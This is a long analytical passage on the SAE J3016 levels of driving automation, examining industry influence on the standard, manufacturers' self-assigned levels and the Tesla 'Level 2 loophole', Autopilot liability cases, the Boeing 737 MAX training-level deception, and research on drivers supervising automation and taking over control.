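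The committee departed from industry practice in several places. It defined Level 5 even though nobody was selling a Level 5 car. SAE also advises against the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", which were popular with the public and the press, because people used them inconsistently and often applied them to Level 1 and 2 features. It forbids fractional levels such as 2.5. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, answered a question about suppliers who advertised "Level 2-Plus" by saying "There is no such thing". Such a label would help suppliers by making a product sound better than Level 2 without the obligations of Level 3.

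SAE's principle was to start with what others had done and change only what was necessary, which probably affected the intermediate levels most. BASt had already defined partial and high automation, in which a person supervises the machine or waits to take over. Nobody had to persuade the committee to create these classes, and anyone who wanted to remove them would have had to argue for it.

The text should also be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". But Wendling said in the 2021 interview that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". There is a chart for the public, which SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) says was meant to clarify and simplify the levels for consumers.

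Wendling said her group tried to draw the levels but found no correct way to depict watching for hazards and responding to them, which is the part of driving that separates Level 2 from Level 3. The revised chart therefore uses words to inform people at Level 3 that they are not driving, even if they are in the driver's seat. The wording is clear, but one sentence on a chart may not be enough to explain the distinction.

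### Who led the work

When Wendling gave an earlier interview, Gardner Web's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, she was a principal engineer at Mercedes-Benz's North American research company and chaired the task force that wrote the definitions. By the 2021 interview she had moved to a research firm, Quantitative Scientific Solutions. In March 2022 George Nicols chaired SAE's automated driving task force, and his correspondence address was a Toyota research centre in Michigan. Andy Christensen, a Nissan employee, drew the graphics with help from SAE staff. Wendling also said Americans were the main authors of the editions before 2021, which left the joint group with ISO a fair amount of North American jargon to remove.

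So people employed by carmakers held some of the most influential positions. This doesn't show how many of the other members worked for carmakers, or how they divided on any sentence. Smith describes the committee as including both government and industry experts.

In the foreword to J3016, SAE concludes that its standards represent "optimal technical content" because its rules require members to act as individuals. This does not follow, because engineers who speak only for themselves still know their employer's products best and can sincerely believe that what their employer builds is sensible. The rule may stop a company from dictating a vote, but it does not add viewpoints that none of the participants hold.

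In the earlier interview, Wendling said it was obvious when the committee began that development would be "significantly encumbered" unless engineers, legislators and regulators used the same definitions. SAE planned to offer J3016 without a licence fee so that legislatures could adopt it and "expedite deployment of self-driving technologies". A company that hopes to sell such cars would want faster deployment, but so might someone who expects them to save lives. A common vocabulary also helps a legislature that wants to restrict them.

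### The carmakers' letter

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) represents the companies that make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States. In March 2022 it wrote to Nicols, care of Toyota, praising J3016 as a "critical foundational document for the industry." It also said that consumers and policymakers were still confusing Level 2 with Levels 3 to 5, particularly over what the person in the driver's seat had to do.

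The association asked SAE to discuss further explanatory material or changes to J3016 that would make the difference clearer. It said the latest chart had helped and offered its members' support for SAE's work. It did not ask SAE to relax a definition, create a new level or make Level 2 sound more capable.

The request was reasonable, since drivers are safer when they understand that Level 2 requires constant attention. It also served the carmakers. A clear line between Level 2 and higher levels helps them argue that the driver was responsible in a Level 2 crash, and keeps such crashes from damaging the reputation of more automated cars. In the same letter, the association said it was lobbying for a federal framework to deploy automated driving "at scale".

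The letter suggests that the two sides were familiar with each other. A trade association for carmakers wrote to a chair it could reach at a carmaker, copied other SAE task force leaders, and proposed a meeting within weeks. Consumer groups could have written too, but they were less likely to know the recipients.

### A convention that looks like a ranking

Critics argue that the levels now serve technology developers better than they serve the public. Numbered steps make more automation look like progress and Level 5 look like the natural goal. The number alone is also little guide to where a vehicle can operate, so a developer can announce a Level 4 car without disclosing its limits.

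SAE answers both complaints in J3016, which states that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and not ranks. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3, nor necessarily more sophisticated. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature must therefore include its operational design domain as well as its level.

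But the format suggests a ranking despite the disclaimer. SAE admits that it combined the division of roles and the operating conditions into one set of levels "for simplicity". It gave the levels consecutive numbers and names that run from "partial" through "high" to "full". In section 8.14, it lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scheme. The person does have less to do at each level, but a reader can easily mistake that order for an order of quality. Most people who see the numbers in an advertisement will not read a disclaimer on page 36.

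Wendling defended J3016 as a convention. It could have been different, she said, but it is comprehensive and coherent, and people could not have these arguments without it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a report that SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, makes a similar case. It describes how the standard first gave engineers a common vocabulary and how later versions covered human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance more fully.

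This is a good defence of having a shared vocabulary but a weaker defence of choosing these levels, since people could also have argued using NHTSA's. Wendling had a better reply to the charge that the levels help developers mislead people. She said that a company that promises Level 3 but delivers a feature needing constant supervision risks serious liability, and that competitors are likely to point out the discrepancy. A precise definition makes that accusation possible, but it offers less protection against a company that states the correct level while its advertising implies that the feature can do more.

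The critics are right about the impression the numbers give. Their broader claim, that developers now gain more than the public does, is plausible but hard to test, because the same levels help developers raise money, regulators write narrow rules and injured passengers explain what went wrong.

### Testing the committee's choices

The 2021 edition distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, a choice with an obvious commercial benefit for driverless taxi companies. Suppose a driverless taxi is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, can pass only by crossing a double yellow line, and contacts the company's operations centre. If a person there steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the taxi is Level 3. If the person instead sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the taxi is Level 4.

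Wendling called this one of the thorniest issues the joint group dealt with, and said that the distinction was particularly important for companies running driverless vehicles in cities. The four questions about influence give mixed answers here:

1. What did the companies want? They cared about the distinction, according to the chair. A memo from one of them would be better evidence, and would show which wording it preferred.
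2. What alternative was available? The group could have put every vehicle that sometimes needs a person's help to continue in a class of its own, which would have told the public more about how much the fleet depends on its staff.
3. What did the companies do? Nothing in the interview or the text shows who proposed the wording or whether anyone opposed it.
4. Did the text change as a result? SAE added the definitions in 2021, but there was also a sound technical reason for them. A taxi that only receives advice still does all the driving, and can stop safely if nobody answers.

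It is fair to infer that the companies' needs put the issue on the agenda. There is no good evidence of capture.

Both government lists included a class in which a driver supervises the system and another in which a person waits to take over. SAE's committee therefore did not invent these intermediate levels, and a committee without any carmakers might well have kept both. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that industry influence explains them. Industry may have had some influence on the German list, since a public institute can also recruit experts from companies, but that would need separate evidence.

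Company authorship could better explain why SAE attached no safety conditions to those levels. BASt had discussed design measures against overreliance, so the idea was available. But this too has an innocent explanation. SAE had assigned driver monitoring to another committee, which was preparing separate guidance on it in 2021, and definitions are easier to use without requirements. No available evidence shows that a company asked the task force to leave such conditions out.

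The carmakers' letter has not yet changed the standard. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, has been due for revision since June 2023, but in September 2026 the British standards body's catalogue still listed the 2021 text as current and under review. The revision will be a better test of industry influence than the original was, because the drafters now have years of experience with Level 2 cars on public roads and a written request from the industry. Anyone who can see the drafts and comments will be able to compare that request with the revised standard.

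## Classification by the maker, and its effect on liability

Even when a committee defines levels carefully, someone has to decide which products belong in each one. For cars, the manufacturer decides. The level affects what the manufacturer must pay for after a crash and what it must prove before it can put the car on the road, which gives it a reason to choose the lowest level it can defend. Similarly, an AI developer that assesses its own models has a reason to find them slightly short of a threshold.

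### The design-intent rule

Section 8.2 of SAE International's J3016 says that a feature's level is "assigned, rather than measured", and that it reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. The reason given is that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively identify the level.

It makes sense for the manufacturer to state a car's level of automation, because someone has to and the manufacturer knows the design best. A road test can't reveal the level. A car that drives for a thousand hours without help from the person behind the wheel could be a Level 4 car, or a good Level 2 car whose driver was lucky. The two differ in who has to act when something goes wrong.

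A feature's level doesn't change when the feature or its user performs badly. In SAE's examples, a Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it meets a road it can't handle, and the user of a Level 3 feature is still the person who must take over, even after improperly falling asleep. Without this rule, a car's level would change whenever its driver fell asleep. But the rule also means that crashes alone can't prove that a manufacturer chose the wrong level.

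A company developing a driverless car usually needs a person on board to supervise the prototype, and could use this to classify the car as Level 2. SAE anticipated this abuse and says the level depends on the "production design intent", so a feature designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

J3016 is weak here because it names nobody to check the declared intent. A manufacturer doesn't have to write it down, show evidence for it or tell anyone when it changes. A company can test a future driverless car as Level 2 just by saying that the version it plans to sell will need supervision. Section 8.2 also doesn't cover a company with two honest intentions, such as selling a supervised feature now and removing the supervision once the software is good enough.

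### Full Self-Driving as Level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is the best-known example of a system that is hard to classify. In October 2020, Tesla began giving a limited number of employees and customers a test version that could drive on city streets. California required a permit to test Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicles on public roads, but not to test a Level 2 feature. A company with a permit had to train its test drivers, carry $5 million in insurance, and report its collisions and each time the automation disengaged.

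Tesla explained its classification in letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In November 2020 it listed what the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The driver therefore had to watch the road, which defines Level 2.

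Classification under section 8.2 depends on the plan for the finished product, so this list can't settle the matter. An unfinished robotaxi would also fail to recognise construction zones. In December, Tesla's lawyer wrote that "we do not expect significant enhancements" in how the software detected and responded to hazards, or any other change that would shift the whole driving task to the system, according to The Deep Dive. The final release would therefore also be Level 2. In the same correspondence, Carscoops reported, Tesla said that none of its features, "whether singularly or collectively", made its cars autonomous.

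In January 2021, however, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. In March, DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about such claims. They wrote in a memo, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". Insurance Journal (2021) quotes the next sentence: "Tesla is at Level 2 currently."

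Moore's answer is good evidence of what the software could do in March 2021, but much weaker evidence of what Tesla was trying to build, because the word "currently" leaves the intended product open. If Musk's statements described the real plan, customers were supervising a prototype of a more automated feature, and under section 8.2 that supervision doesn't make the prototype Level 2. If the lawyer's letter described the real plan, Level 2 was correct.

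Tesla can reasonably reply that levels apply to individual features. The city-streets feature could stay at Level 2 permanently, and a later self-driving feature could be a separate product with its own level. But if the later feature arrives as a software update to the earlier one, the distinction is mostly formal.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he accuses the industry of using it to put autonomous test platforms on public roads while evading oversight. He also accuses companies of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation, although it is explicitly not a safety standard. He proposes separating ordinary production features, which resemble cruise control, from test platforms, and requiring companies to run the test platforms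 under J3018, a separate SAE document on safe testing on public roads.

Koopman is right that an ordinary car owner is a poor substitute for a trained test driver. But his proposal needs a way to identify test platforms, and in 2021 whether a car counted as one depended largely on what the company was trying to build. A regulator would have to look at the company's internal plans or choose a criterion that anyone can observe from outside the car.

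Regulators have not chosen either course. California's DMV said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering whether FSD fell outside its permit rules, but the case it then pursued concerned advertising and did not change the software's level. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name.

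NHTSA, the federal regulator, also started from Tesla's classification. In an information request for a 2024 investigation into FSD, it called FSD a "partial automation system", which is J3016's name for Level 2, and took definitions from J3016. The Level 2 classification didn't protect Tesla from the investigation, since NHTSA can order a recall of any car with a safety defect, whatever its level. The level mattered more before the cars went on the road, because it determined whether Tesla needed permission.

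In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, using a version of FSD with nobody in the driver's seat. The launch shows how hard it would have been for an official to rely on one letter about a product that kept changing, though it doesn't prove what the company intended in 2020.

### What the label could be worth

A hypothetical example shows how much money could depend on a feature's level. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year with the feature switched on, for a total of 1 billion miles. If they have one injury crash per 2 million miles, that is 500 crashes a year. At an average of $200,000 each, the crashes cost $100 million a year.

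Suppose also that the manufacturer bears 10% of this cost at Level 2, where the driver should have been watching, and 90% at Level 3.

| Invented example, per year | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 500 | 500 |
| Total cost of crashes | $100 million | $100 million |
| Manufacturer's share | 10% | 90% |
| Manufacturer pays | $10 million | $90 million |
| Manufacturer pays per car | $100 | $900 |

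The Level 2 label saves the manufacturer $80 million a year, or $800 per car. Drivers, insurers and victims pay that amount instead, because the crashes are the same with or without the label.

The label can also affect how safe the car is. For example, a design change might cost $50 per car per year and prevent one crash in five, reducing the cost of crashes by $200 per car. The change would clearly be worth making. At Level 3, the manufacturer would save $180 of that $200 and have good reason to make the change. At Level 2, it would save only $20, so making the change would lose it $30 per car.

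Both shares are guesses. J3016 assigns no legal liability, and in most lawsuits a court would divide the blame according to what the driver and the manufacturer did. The example also treats the two levels as the same car with different labels, but a real Level 3 feature has to monitor the road itself and might crash less often. If it crashed half as often, the manufacturer would pay $45 million at Level 3, and the label would be worth $350 per car instead of $800. Buyers may also pay more for a feature that lets them stop watching the road.

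### Products just below the line

If the Level 2 label is valuable to manufacturers, many products should fall just below Level 3. Manufacturers would keep adding automation while leaving the driver responsible, and would be slow to sell anything at Level 3 or above.

Car companies and their suppliers now use the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which SAE does not recognise, to advertise cars that change lanes, respond to traffic lights and make turns under a driver's supervision.

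In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman called FSD the "poster child" for Level 2+ systems and predicted that many more companies would try them over the next five years as they gave up on robotaxis. He proposed making Level 2+ an official category and regulating it together with Level 3. A feature would count as Level 2+ if it could take the car from one road to another, by turning at an intersection or using a motorway ramp. Changing lanes on the same road would still be Level 2.

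Koopman's test avoids the weakness of section 8.2 because an inspector could apply it by riding in the car, without asking what the manufacturer intends. A company could still stay just under the test's threshold by leaving out turns at intersections, but it would then be selling a car that did less. Koopman concedes that some cases would depend on the exact definition of a roadway. He groups Level 2+ with Level 3 on the grounds that people pay less attention as the automation gets better, a claim that needs support from evidence on crashes and attention.

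The second part of the prediction also seems to fit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, had shelved a Level 3 system it had presented as ready only months before. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class and concentrated instead on a supervised system for city streets, the kind its technology partner Nvidia markets as "Level 2++".

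But liability is only one possible explanation. According to Reuters, Stellantis was worried about high costs, technical difficulty and whether customers wanted the system. Mercedes's Drive Pilot needed expensive sensors, backup steering and backup brakes. In the United States it worked only in heavy traffic, at up to 40 mph, on certain freeways in California and Nevada. Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year for it, about three times what the label is worth in the invented example. If enough people had paid that, the company could probably have covered a large liability bill and still made money. A traffic-jam feature that few people wanted might well have failed even if drivers had remained responsible for every crash.

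Cost and liability are also hard to separate. Mercedes had said it would take responsibility for Drive Pilot while the system was driving, and a company that does so has a strong reason to install a second set of brakes. Part of what the accounts record as hardware cost therefore comes from accepting liability.

Competition could explain much of the growth of Level 2+. Koopman wrote in 2022 that once a car can keep its lane and avoid most other vehicles, companies feel pressure to add lane changes, merging and traffic lights. Each addition makes the car more attractive without changing the driver's legal position, so a manufacturer could reach "Level 2++" one feature at a time without deliberately avoiding a higher level. But he also expected some companies to abuse the Level 2 label to evade regulation.

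Other companies are still moving toward Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the highway, and Ford announced similar plans in January 2026. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025. These plans make more sense if Level 3 was too expensive and too limited in 2025, and may be less so in 2028, than if liability was the main obstacle, because the companies would be taking on the responsibility that others supposedly withdrew to avoid.

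So far, the pattern matches the prediction but does not show that liability caused it. A better test would compare similar cars in places whose laws shift different amounts of responsibility to the manufacturer at Level 3. If companies sold Level 3 where the shift was small and Level 2+ where it was large, cost and demand would be poor explanations for the difference.

### When the driver is not the only one to blame

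The Level 2 label protects a manufacturer only if courts accept that the driver's duty to watch the road determines who is at fault. Tesla won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance package, when a California jury found that the technology had not caused the crash (Fortune, 2023). But it lost *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads, and was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

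McGee's fault was obvious, and he admitted it. The case against Tesla rested on how it had designed Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive.

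Tesla used the SAE level in its defence. The order lists as undisputed a statement from Tesla's filing that SAE had "designated" Autopilot as a Level 2 system. Under section 8.2, however, the manufacturer assigns the level, not SAE. The filing therefore presented Tesla's own choice as the judgement of an independent engineering society, and the other side apparently did not object.

Tesla then argued that, under SAE's guidance, only the driver of a Level 2 car should decide when to use which features. If so, working on roads it was not meant for would not by itself make Autopilot defective. After the trial, Tesla (2025) added that more than 70 models from many manufacturers had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and that only one, a Cadillac, restricted its system to mapped roads.

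J3016 describes the decision to switch on a Level 2 feature as one of the driver's tasks, but it contains no advice on whether a manufacturer should limit that choice. SAE wrote the document to be consistent with industry practice, so a manufacturer that cites it as a standard the industry has met is partly citing the industry's habits as evidence that those habits were acceptable.

Judge Beth Bloom let the design claims go to a jury. She held that a crash can have several substantial causes, and that McGee's failure to drive safely was not necessarily the only one. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that it was unreasonably dangerous to let untrained people use it where Tesla knew it was unlikely to work. The victim, Benavides Leon, had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. She was not in the Tesla, which Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face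 Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies as another difference from earlier Autopilot cases.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests the jury agreed with the plaintiffs that the system was defective because it wasn't restricted to suitable roads and because it monitored drivers weakly.

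The driver still bore two-thirds of the blame, so being the person in charge mattered a great deal. But the manufacturer's 33% share is far above the 10% in the invented example. At 33%, the manufacturer in that example would pay $33 million a year at Level 2, and the label would be worth $570 per car instead of $800. Punitive damages could eliminate that remaining value, since the $200 million in this one case is twice the yearly cost of all 500 crashes in the example.

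Tesla has serious arguments against the verdict. It says that no car sold in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and that a system built to do so would also brake for hazards that weren't there. McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the monitoring system had little reason to intervene, and only four cars at the time watched drivers with a camera. These points are strong on emergency braking but weaker on where drivers should have been able to use Autopilot, because Tesla had written that it was for highways, and Cadillac had shown that a manufacturer could enforce such a limit. Tesla replies that Cadillac's system was hands-free and relied on maps, while Autopilot was not hands-free and did not rely on maps.

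The plaintiffs also could not prove that a different design would have saved Benavides Leon. One of their experts conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. But under Florida law, they had to prove only that the design was more likely than not a substantial cause, which leaves a jury considerable discretion.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups warned in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the judgment would act as an "innovation tax". They argue that if a company that adds one safety feature can be liable for leaving out others, it may add none. This is a real risk for features such as automatic braking, which help an attentive driver. The argument is less persuasive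 for a convenience feature whose design may have made the driver less attentive, and the two sides disagree about whether Autopilot was such a feature.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that cut, Tesla would owe about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March. One of Tesla's lobbying firms in the state had recently started working on that subject, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

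Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. In one, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and let claims of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead before Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026. Classifying a system at an accurate level may not help a company much if the product's name suggests a higher one. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), so buyers who say Tesla misled them may now have to sue individually.

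### Pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX

J3016 has no outside checker, but adding one might not solve the problem, since the Boeing 737 MAX had one. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, a group within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much extra training pilots of the older version need, using five levels from A to E. Pilots can complete Level A by reading and Level B with a course on a computer. The higher levels require practice on training devices and, at the top, in a flight simulator, which costs airlines more and keeps pilots away from their routes for longer.

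Boeing had a commercial reason to want Level B, because the MAX would be cheaper for airlines already flying the 737 to adopt if their pilots needed no simulator time. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. This is much better evidence of what a company wanted than any available for J3016.

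The concealed fact concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first told the FAA group that MCAS operated only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but later extended it to much lower speeds, such as those shortly after take-off.

In its January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about this change. The pilots learned of it in November 2016, three months after the group had provisionally chosen Level B, and did not correct the group's understanding. The FAA's final report, published in July 2017, set the training at Level B and did not mention MCAS. As a result, manuals and training materials for US airlines did not mention it either.

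Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the company's leaders than about the two pilots. The Justice Department wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The House committee took a broader view and described a company under heavy pressure to avoid simulator training. The price concession to Southwest plausibly explains the pilots' silence, but the agreement does not show that anyone ordered them to stay silent to protect the sale.

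A higher training level also might not have prevented the crashes. Simulator sessions would have helped only if they had included MCAS, and instructors could not teach a danger that the manuals left out. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training that covered MCAS.

The FAA group had the authority to choose the level but depended on Boeing for the facts, and nobody told it when the most important fact changed. An official checking a carmaker's design intent would have the same difficulty. The official would need to see internal plans and test results, not just one letter about the intended product, and the company would need a duty to report any change that might affect the level.

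## The safety record of intermediate levels

The fifth premise of the argument against industry-written taxonomies is that some categories describe unsafe designs. This could mean that all Level 2 and 3 cars are unsafe, however well built, because people cannot do the driver's job at those levels. In that case, regulators should keep these cars off the road. Or it could mean only that a car can meet the definition of Level 2 or 3 and still be unsafe, in which case regulators can allow these cars but set requirements beyond the definitions.

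### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

A Level 2 feature takes over steering and speed control from drivers, who are fairly good at both, and leaves them to watch for its mistakes, which people do badly. Even trained operators have trouble paying attention to a dull task, and watching gets duller as the automation improves. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it stops at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth.

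Some invented numbers show how a better system could be more dangerous:

| Invented example, per million stop signs | Signs the automation misses | How often the driver fails to correct it | Signs the car runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor automation | 500,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 50 |
| Good automation | 1,000 | 1 time in 2 | 500 |
| Excellent automation | 10 | Every time | 10 |

In this example, the good automation is the most dangerous because it still fails fairly often but the driver has stopped expecting it to. With other numbers it could be the safest, so evidence from the road is needed to tell whether a real system has this problem.

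A driver who pays less attention also loses track of the situation. Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba, in his lecture *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* (稲垣, 2018), divided awareness into noticing that something is happening, identifying the cause and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone may notice brake lights at once but need longer to work out which lane is clear. Koopman estimates that someone who has mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to recover full awareness.

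Manual skill decays more slowly. According to Inagaki, a long-haul pilot who flies 800 to 900 hours a year spends only about three of them flying by hand. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected at high altitude because the airspeed readings disagreed. The pilots then mishandled the aircraft, and it crashed.

That flight also shows why takeovers tend to come at a bad moment. Automation usually disengages when conditions become difficult, so a person who has been doing little has to handle the hardest part of the job. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because the system can't alert the driver to a hazard it hasn't detected.

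Designers who started from what people do well would be unlikely to give a person this job. It results from leftover allocation, which gives the driver whatever the designers could not automate. *Unsafe At Any Level* compares being the driver to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop without notice, you must then finish the work at once, and any failure is entirely your fault.

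The article also argues that a designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew that leaving out some precaution systematically leads to accidents of that kind. Since research on monitoring goes back to the 1950s, the article concludes that crashes like the one that killed Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018, were foreseeable. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. He was playing a game on his phone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). This doesn't rebut the article, because the research predicts such inattention.

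Aviation is a better counterexample. Airline pilots supervise automation for most of every flight, yet accidents destroyed less than one aircraft per million departures in the 2000s, down from more than 40 in the 1950s, according to figures in Inagaki's lecture. Automation was only one of many improvements, and pilots train regularly, work in pairs and often have more time to react than drivers do. Still, people can evidently supervise automation safely under the right conditions. *Unsafe At Any Level* allows for this despite its title, since it objects to relying on human supervision "without express consideration" of what the person and the automation each need.

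### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each, researchers timed how long participants took to brake, steer or press a button after the automation, which was driving, asked them to take over or a hazard appeared. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

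Average takeover times in individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people take longer when they have more time. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, which is clearer evidence of danger than the 19.79-second average. Participants were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

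This last result suggests that the experiments overstate how well drivers take over. Someone who has just practised a takeover, or knows that one is likely, is better prepared than an owner whose car has driven without trouble for months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a talk on the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that averages don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. They also noted that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

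The experiments provide more evidence about Level 3 than Level 2. In 486 of the 520 test conditions, the system asked the driver to take over, as a Level 3 car should. Far fewer conditions tested the typical Level 2 failure, in which the car drives on toward a hazard without asking the driver to take over.

### If nobody takes over

In 2018, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale, criticised Level 3 for what happens when a driver does not respond to a request to take over. As they read the 2016 edition of J3016, the system switches off an appropriate time after the request, so if the driver is asleep, nobody is then in control of the car.

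They compared this with three alternatives by estimating the value of each possible outcome. The table lists the four designs from worst to best.

| What the system tells the driver | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|
| Take over now, because the system is switching off | Nobody controls the car, starting immediately |
| Take over within a set time (the Level 3 design) | Nobody controls the car once the time is up |
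| Take over within a set time, or refuse | Nobody controls the car once the time is up, although an explicit refusal would have kept the system driving |
| Take over, and the system will switch off once you have | The system keeps control and brings the car to a safe stop |

The ranking comes from a model, not from tests with drivers, but it is hard to dispute, because a system that waits until someone has taken over avoids the worst outcome of the other three. The main objection is that the system may be requesting a takeover because it can no longer drive, in which case it can stop safely only if the maker has installed backup brakes, steering and sensors.

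Inagaki and Sheridan also found that their preferred design did not fit any of the 2016 levels, although the 2014 edition had covered it under "High Automation". It was no longer Level 3 because it did not depend on the driver's response, and it was not Level 4 because a Level 4 system was supposed to operate without requesting help. They proposed widening Level 3 to include the design or adding a level between 3 and 4.

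The 2021 edition allows but does not require a Level 3 car to have some ability to stop itself safely, so a maker can build something close to the better design and still call it Level 3.

### What crash investigators found

NHTSA spent almost three years investigating Tesla's Autopilot and reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded 489, mostly because it had too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident. At least 13 crashes were fatal.

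For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that this was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments, so many of these drivers probably had time to react but were not watching.

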